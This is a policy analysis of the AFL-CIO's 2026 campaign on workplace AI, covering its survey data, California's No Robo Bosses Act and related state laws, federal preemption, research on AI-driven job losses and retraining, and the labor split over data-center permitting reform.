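At the National Press Club in April 2026, Shuler told a story about an Amazon worker's death. According to the club's summary, an algorithm denied a reassignment to a worker with back pain, who then died on the job, and managers told colleagues to work around the body. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reported from the same event that an AI system had told a worker who felt ill to keep working or risk dismissal. Neither account gives the worker's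 name, the place or the date. The Guardian reported in 2023 that staff at an Amazon warehouse in Colorado had kept working near a colleague's body, but that worker had died of a cardiac event, and the report did not attribute the death to an algorithm. Shuler's story is therefore weak evidence that software caused a death.

### The AFL-CIO's survey

To show that workers want these safeguards, the AFL-CIO published results on May 12, 2026, from a survey by the polling firm David Binder Research. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports a sample of 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Shuler had spoken at the Press Club of a four-month survey of more than 1,200 workers. Her total may include other parts of the research, which also drew on focus groups and on surveys by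 the polling group Data for Progress. The difference between voters and workers matters a little, because registered voters include retirees and exclude workers who are not citizens.

Accounts also differ on what 95% of respondents supported. The National Press Club reported that they said AI "should not be used" for hiring, firing or setting pay. People's World quotes the survey item as a proposal to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers and their employment. Someone could agree with that and still be happy for software to rank applicants or recommend a raise, so the result does not show that 95% want AI kept out of these decisions.

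In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI is used to monitor their work. Only 7% of those currently working said their employer had disclosed how or when it uses AI to monitor them, while 70% said it had not. Shuler calls this "a 10-to-1 gap". But an employer that does not monitor workers with AI has nothing to disclose, and only about half of respondents said their employer used AI at all. The survey therefore does not show how many workers are secretly monitored.

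It also asked about protections without mentioning what they might cost. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 79% of voters in a separate Data for Progress poll said employers should not use AI without meaningful human oversight. The federation's release reported differences of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, oversight and worker voice.

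### Why Shuler turned to the states

Congress has not turned this support into law. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the labor board who now leads the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, described federal progress to Axios as "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets. State legislatures offered the unions a better chance. Lorena Gonzalez of California and her Massachusetts counterpart, Chrissy Lynch, chair the AFL-CIO's task force on state AI laws.

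Their most important test was in California, where the legislature passed SB 7 in 2025. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, quotes him as objecting to burdens on employers "using even the most innocuous tools".

Shuler went to Sacramento early in 2026 to support a new attempt. Labor leaders told Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, that his decisions on AI would affect their support. He finished acting on the year's bills on September 30, and unions got seven of the nine on their list, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). He vetoed the other two, which concerned health care workers. Shuler called the new laws "an essential step forward" in a statement released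 by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

The main law is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. If the warehouse worker lived in California, her employer could not fire her solely on the software's recommendation. If the employer relied primarily on the software, a person would have to corroborate the result, and the employer could not use it if that person found it inaccurate or misleading. She would receive a written notice naming someone to contact, and she could ask for a description of the data used against her. The state's labor commissioner could seek her reinstatement and a penalty of $500 per violation.

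The law still omits much of what the federation wants. It covers discipline and dismissal, but not pay or scheduling. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) noted that legislators dropped SB 7's requirement that employers notify workers before using the software. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue and let employers provide a description of workers' data instead of a copy of 12 months of it. They changed "worker" to "employee" and deleted references to "deactivation", app companies' term for cutting off a driver, so the law probably does not protect drivers who work as contractors.

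The corroboration requirement is the weakest part. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that under the version that passed, the reviewer can use the same data as the software. If a jammed conveyor made a worker look idle, the reviewer could check the scanner's records, see the same idle time and wrongly confirm the software's finding. An employer might also avoid the review by arguing that the software was only one factor among several.

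SB 947 does address organizing, by barring employers from using software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls this provision unique. Newsom also signed AB 1331, which bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and AB 1883, which bans tools that infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she had struggled with software that scores her empathy.

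Other states have done less. Minnesota's legislature adjourned in May 2026 without acting on AI at work, according to The Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026). In September the AFL-CIO began a campaign for New Jersey's FAIR Act (Pizarro, *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign*, 2026). The bill would restrict off-duty surveillance through workers' devices and prohibit AI discrimination in hiring and firing, according to the campaign's site, FAIR Act NJ (2026).

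### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could undo these gains through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of American AI dominance. The order does not cancel any state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

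In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years and require audits of the largest AI developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the preemption applied to state laws on AI development. SB 947 might have survived because it governs how employers use software, although employers could have argued in court that it was preempted.

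By early December, Congress had still not passed a general override of state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to persist after the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Labor still faces some risk because Democrats might accept preemption in exchange for stricter rules on AI developers.

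Businesses have a reasonable case for one national rule. Under separate state laws, a company that uses the same software in 30 states would have to track 30 definitions of an automated decision and write different notices. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, recommends that they inventory every tool that scores or schedules workers, train reviewers, document each review and check their vendors' contracts. SB 947 applies to employers of any size, and a small firm has fewer employees over whom to spread those costs. Some firms may abandon useful software, including tools that are fairer than the managers they assist.

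Labor replies that Congress should not remove state protections without adequate replacements. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and its allies wrote to Congress in 2026 that unregulated workplace AI endangers workers' rights, privacy and economic stability, according to the Economic Policy Institute (2026). Employers already manage different state rules on wages and leave. Congress could also set minimum protections and let states exceed them, as it does with the minimum wage, but that would not give businesses the single rule they want.

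## Protecting jobs and supporting workers who lose them

Rules on surveillance and automated firing would not stop an employer from replacing workers with software. The AFL-CIO wants to prevent such job losses where it can and to support the people who lose their jobs anyway. In its principles, it asks employers to use AI to "augment and improve job quality" rather than "jettison millions of workers from their jobs". Convention delegates listed both aims under "guarantees" in *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, better known as Resolution 7.

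### The lesson of NAFTA

Both documents compare AI with trade policy. The North American Free Trade Agreement, or NAFTA, began removing most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. Supporters expected the United States as a whole to gain and promised help for workers who lost out. The federation says companies and investors took the gains and left working families with the cost.

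Some workers did lose heavily. Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren compared wages in the 1990 and 2000 censuses and found that, among high school dropouts, wage growth was as much as 17 percentage points lower in the industries that lost the most tariff protection than in unaffected industries. The promised help was also small. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American regions exposed to Chinese imports and found that government benefits rose by about $58 per resident for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program designed for these workers, supplied 23 cents of that. Most of the rest came from medical, disability and retirement benefits.

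This supports the federation's view that help should be in place before workers lose their jobs. The comparison fits less well for who is harmed, because imports hit factory towns with few other employers, whereas AI can do a lot of the office work found in large cities. A displaced office worker there has more places to apply, unless those employers are cutting the same jobs.

### When augmenting a job eliminates it

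Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied software that suggests answers to customer support agents. Among 5,172 agents, it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and the least experienced agents gained the most. The agents kept doing the work and did it better, which is what the federation means by augmenting a job.

But if the number of calls stays the same, about 174 agents can now do the work of 200. The jobs of the other 26 depend on whether demand grows and on what the company decides about staffing. A rule that AI must augment workers would therefore also have to limit staff cuts. The federation has not written such a rule or said how many jobs an employer should have to keep, or for how long.

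A permanent job guarantee would be hard to defend, because customers would pay for work that no longer needed doing. A temporary guarantee, under which the company shrinks only as people leave, costs much less and protects the current staff, but it doesn't help the people who would have been hired to replace them.

### Consent and pay for creative work

The federation's demands are more specific for creative workers. It says no one should train AI on their work without explicit consent and compensation, and it wants protection for their voices and likenesses. According to Resolution 7, more than 5 million people work in film, television, music and related fields. Many of them earn pay and contributions to their health and pension plans when copyrighted work is sold or licensed, and AI-generated substitutes could reduce those sales.

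AI companies argue that training is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a license, and the courts have not fully settled the question. Even if the unions won, license fees would go first to the copyright owner. For a film, that is usually the studio, so a screenwriter would get a share only if the union's contract required it. The studio could also consent to the training over its writers' objections.

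The delegates back the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Such protection now depends mostly on state law. People could sue those who made or knowingly distributed an unauthorized replica. The bill would apply to companies that never signed a Hollywood contract, but it would not stop a producer from casting a synthetic performer who doesn't resemble a real person.

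### Forty jobs at a call center

Suppose the call center buys a system that answers calls by itself, and cuts 40 of its 200 jobs. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which at a site this size means at least 50 people and at least 33% of the staff. Forty jobs is below both thresholds, so the company doesn't have to give notice. It could generally dismiss up to 65 people without triggering the mass-layoff rule. If it cut another 40 jobs within 90 days, the two rounds would usually count as one layoff, but the company could avoid this by waiting longer.

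The AFL-CIO wants "proper advanced notice of a reduction in jobs or job functions". It sets no minimum number of job losses, so the 40 agents would presumably get notice. The words "job functions" suggest that agents should also be told before software takes over all the billing calls, for example, even if no one loses a job. But the AFL-CIO does not specify how much notice they would get or what an employer would owe for failing to give it.

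The length of notice matters because people can look for work while they are still being paid. In Sweden, where workers aged 55 and over often get longer notice, Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues found that those with longer notice went on to better-paid jobs.

The federation also asks for "meaningful reemployment and income support", but again doesn't specify how much, for how long or who would pay. The benefits the 40 agents get now depend on their state. Someone who earned $800 a week could collect roughly $400 a week for 26 weeks in Massachusetts, or $10,400. Florida has in recent years capped benefits at $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300. Employers fund these benefits through a payroll tax, and those that lay off more people generally pay a higher rate. But some states tax only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, which limits what a layoff costs the company.

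The company might not need layoffs. Call centers often have high turnover, and if 40% of agents leave each year, this one would shrink by 40 people in six months by not replacing those who left. No one would receive notice or benefits, and the people who would have been hired would never know about the jobs.

### How many jobs AI has eliminated

Layoff counts don't include that kind of loss. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for about 55,000 announced job cuts in 2025, less than 5% of the total it recorded. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people in a normal year. Employers' explanations are also unreliable, because a company may blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to escape criticism.

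Payroll records are better evidence. In a paper first released in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data on millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, but higher interest rates and the end of a technology hiring boom may still explain part of the drop.

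Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The average effect of AI chatbots on both was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out changes larger than 1%.

By 2025, AI had probably kept some young Americans from getting a first job without causing widespread unemployment. Both studies mostly concern systems that helped people with tasks. AI can now do far more work unaided, so small job losses up to 2025 are weak evidence that losses will stay small.

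### Three federal proposals

One answer is to improve unemployment insurance, the subject of a brief in a joint series by the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. An advantage of the program is that laid-off workers don't have to prove that AI was the cause. But most unemployed Americans receive no benefits, and people looking for a first job normally can't qualify.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for the same reason. It would not provide any money to workers. The reports would include the jobs left open by the call center's hiring freeze, if the company admitted that AI was the reason. Senator Mark Kelly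 and two Republicans have proposed a different way to measure the problem, the AI DATA Act. According to *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*, from Kelly's office, the bill would strengthen the government's labor market surveys, which depend less on what employers choose to disclose.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act goes furthest on who pays. It would tax large technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund for training, apprenticeships, paid work that leads to a credential, and stronger unemployment benefits. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, includes praise from Randi Weingarten of the AFT, an AFL-CIO affiliate, and Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, which is outside the federation.

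The federation is closest to the unemployment insurance brief because its own institute helps produce the series the brief belongs to, although delegates have not adopted the brief as policy. There is no clear sign that Shuler or the AFL-CIO has endorsed the Clarity Act or Kelly's Act. Shuler did commend Kelly in *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, published by Senator Mark Kelly's office, but for the letter rather than the bill. The bill's tax on technology companies does fit Resolution 7 well.

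### Does retraining work?

The federation dismisses many existing courses as "low-quality band-aid training programs" and wants union programs and registered apprenticeships instead. It has a point about the courses. In a federal experiment, researchers led by Kenneth Fortson at Mathematica randomly assigned about 36,000 job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. Access to government-funded training did not raise earnings over the next 30 months, but one-on-one help from staff did. Some people without the funding found training elsewhere, so the experiment may understate the benefits of training.

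Resolution 7 also calls on Congress to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Delegates credit it with "a long track record of success", but evaluations have reached different results. In 2012, Peter Schochet and colleagues matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Benjamin Hyman later used the fact that approval depended partly on luck, because some government investigators approved more applications than others. Among about 300,000 workers, those who got in because of a lenient investigator earned roughly $50,000 more over ten years, even after giving up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Hyman's method is more convincing, because matching can miss ways in which people who need retraining were already worse off. But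 he found the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

The most encouraging experimental results come from programs that train people for particular industries with vacancies. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several and found earnings gains of roughly a tenth to a third. These programs screened their applicants and served mostly low-wage workers, so a laid-off accountant might not gain as much. Apprenticeships also tie training to available work, since an apprentice has a job from the first day.

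Employers take on apprentices only if they need workers, which limits how many people apprenticeships can help. The United States had about 680,000 registered apprentices in 2024 and about 2.8 million customer service representatives. Even doubling the number of apprentices would make room for only about a quarter of those representatives.

Retraining helps when work moves from one occupation to another, but a call center agent who spends two years learning bookkeeping may find that AI can do that work too. Manual trades look safer for now. If AI and robots came to do most of the work that people retrain for, better courses would not create the missing jobs, and people would need another source of income if there were much less paid work overall.

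### A share of the gains

Resolution 7 calls for policies that let workers "share in the economic gains that technology brings", but it does not specify which ones. If 160 full-time agents can now do all the work at the call center, the company could instead keep all 200 on a 32-hour week, which comes to the same 6,400 hours. If it paid them the same weekly wage, the workers would receive the whole gain as free time, and the company would have no payroll savings to help pay for the software. A 36-hour week would split the gain evenly, but the company would need other work to fill the extra hours.

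A union can bargain over hours and pay where it has members. Sharing the gains with everyone else would take taxes, cash payments or public ownership. Kelly's fund is one version, although it is mainly meant to help people back into work. Shuler is unenthusiastic about giving the government equity in AI companies, which leaves the federation without a clear plan for a future in which many people could not find any work.

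### The split over data centers

Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers who build AI data centers are among the union members who benefit most from AI. They get well-paid work, and their unions can use the projects to train apprentices. Other unions want to slow or stop construction. Shuler and leaders of state federations reject a moratorium.

The division became public over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It passed the Senate 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House 249 to 176 on December 1, according to McIntosh's *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later. The law speeds up federal environmental reviews for energy projects and data centers, and makes data centers cover the grid costs of the power they use. It also limits who can sue over a project and makes it harder for courts to block construction, the Altoona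 Mirror reported in *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026).

McIntosh wrote that the AFL-CIO supported the bill, along with the building trades and the IBEW, Shuler's own union. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers also told its members that the federation was in favor, and said that permitting delays "stall the projects that put Boilermakers to work" (*Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY*, 2026). The federation's position follows from Resolution 7, in which delegates called for permitting reform with union jobs and faster projects.

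One of the federation's own affiliates opposed the bill. Johnson (2026), in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, reproduced a letter from Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, which belongs to the AFL-CIO through the CWA. Nelson supported updating the permitting laws but objected that this bill would help "trillion-dollar corporations to override community voices". She wanted federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment, with local negotiations building on them. The West Coast dockworkers' union, which is outside the federation, objected to data centers on public land, and ILWU (2026) warned of effects on water supplies and energy costs.

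Critics say the split is why labor cannot lead the opposition to AI. Most Democrats in Congress voted against the bill, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The federation's support for the bill is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum to politicians in Resolution 7. Voters who are angry about data centers may now look to environmental groups or local campaigns instead of labor.

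The building trades have a good answer to part of this. If unions refused the work, nonunion contractors would do much of it, and the call center could still buy its software from a company with servers in another state. Many of the projects the law speeds up are power lines, wind farms and solar plants. The construction jobs end when the project is finished, as most construction jobs do, but the apprentices keep their skills.

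A better criticism is that the federation could have asked for more in return. AI companies wanted faster permits, and labor's support mattered because the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The law makes data centers pay for the electricity infrastructure they require. Unions could have pressed for a similar charge to support workers displaced by the data centers' customers, which would have given both electricians and call center agents a reason to back the bill.
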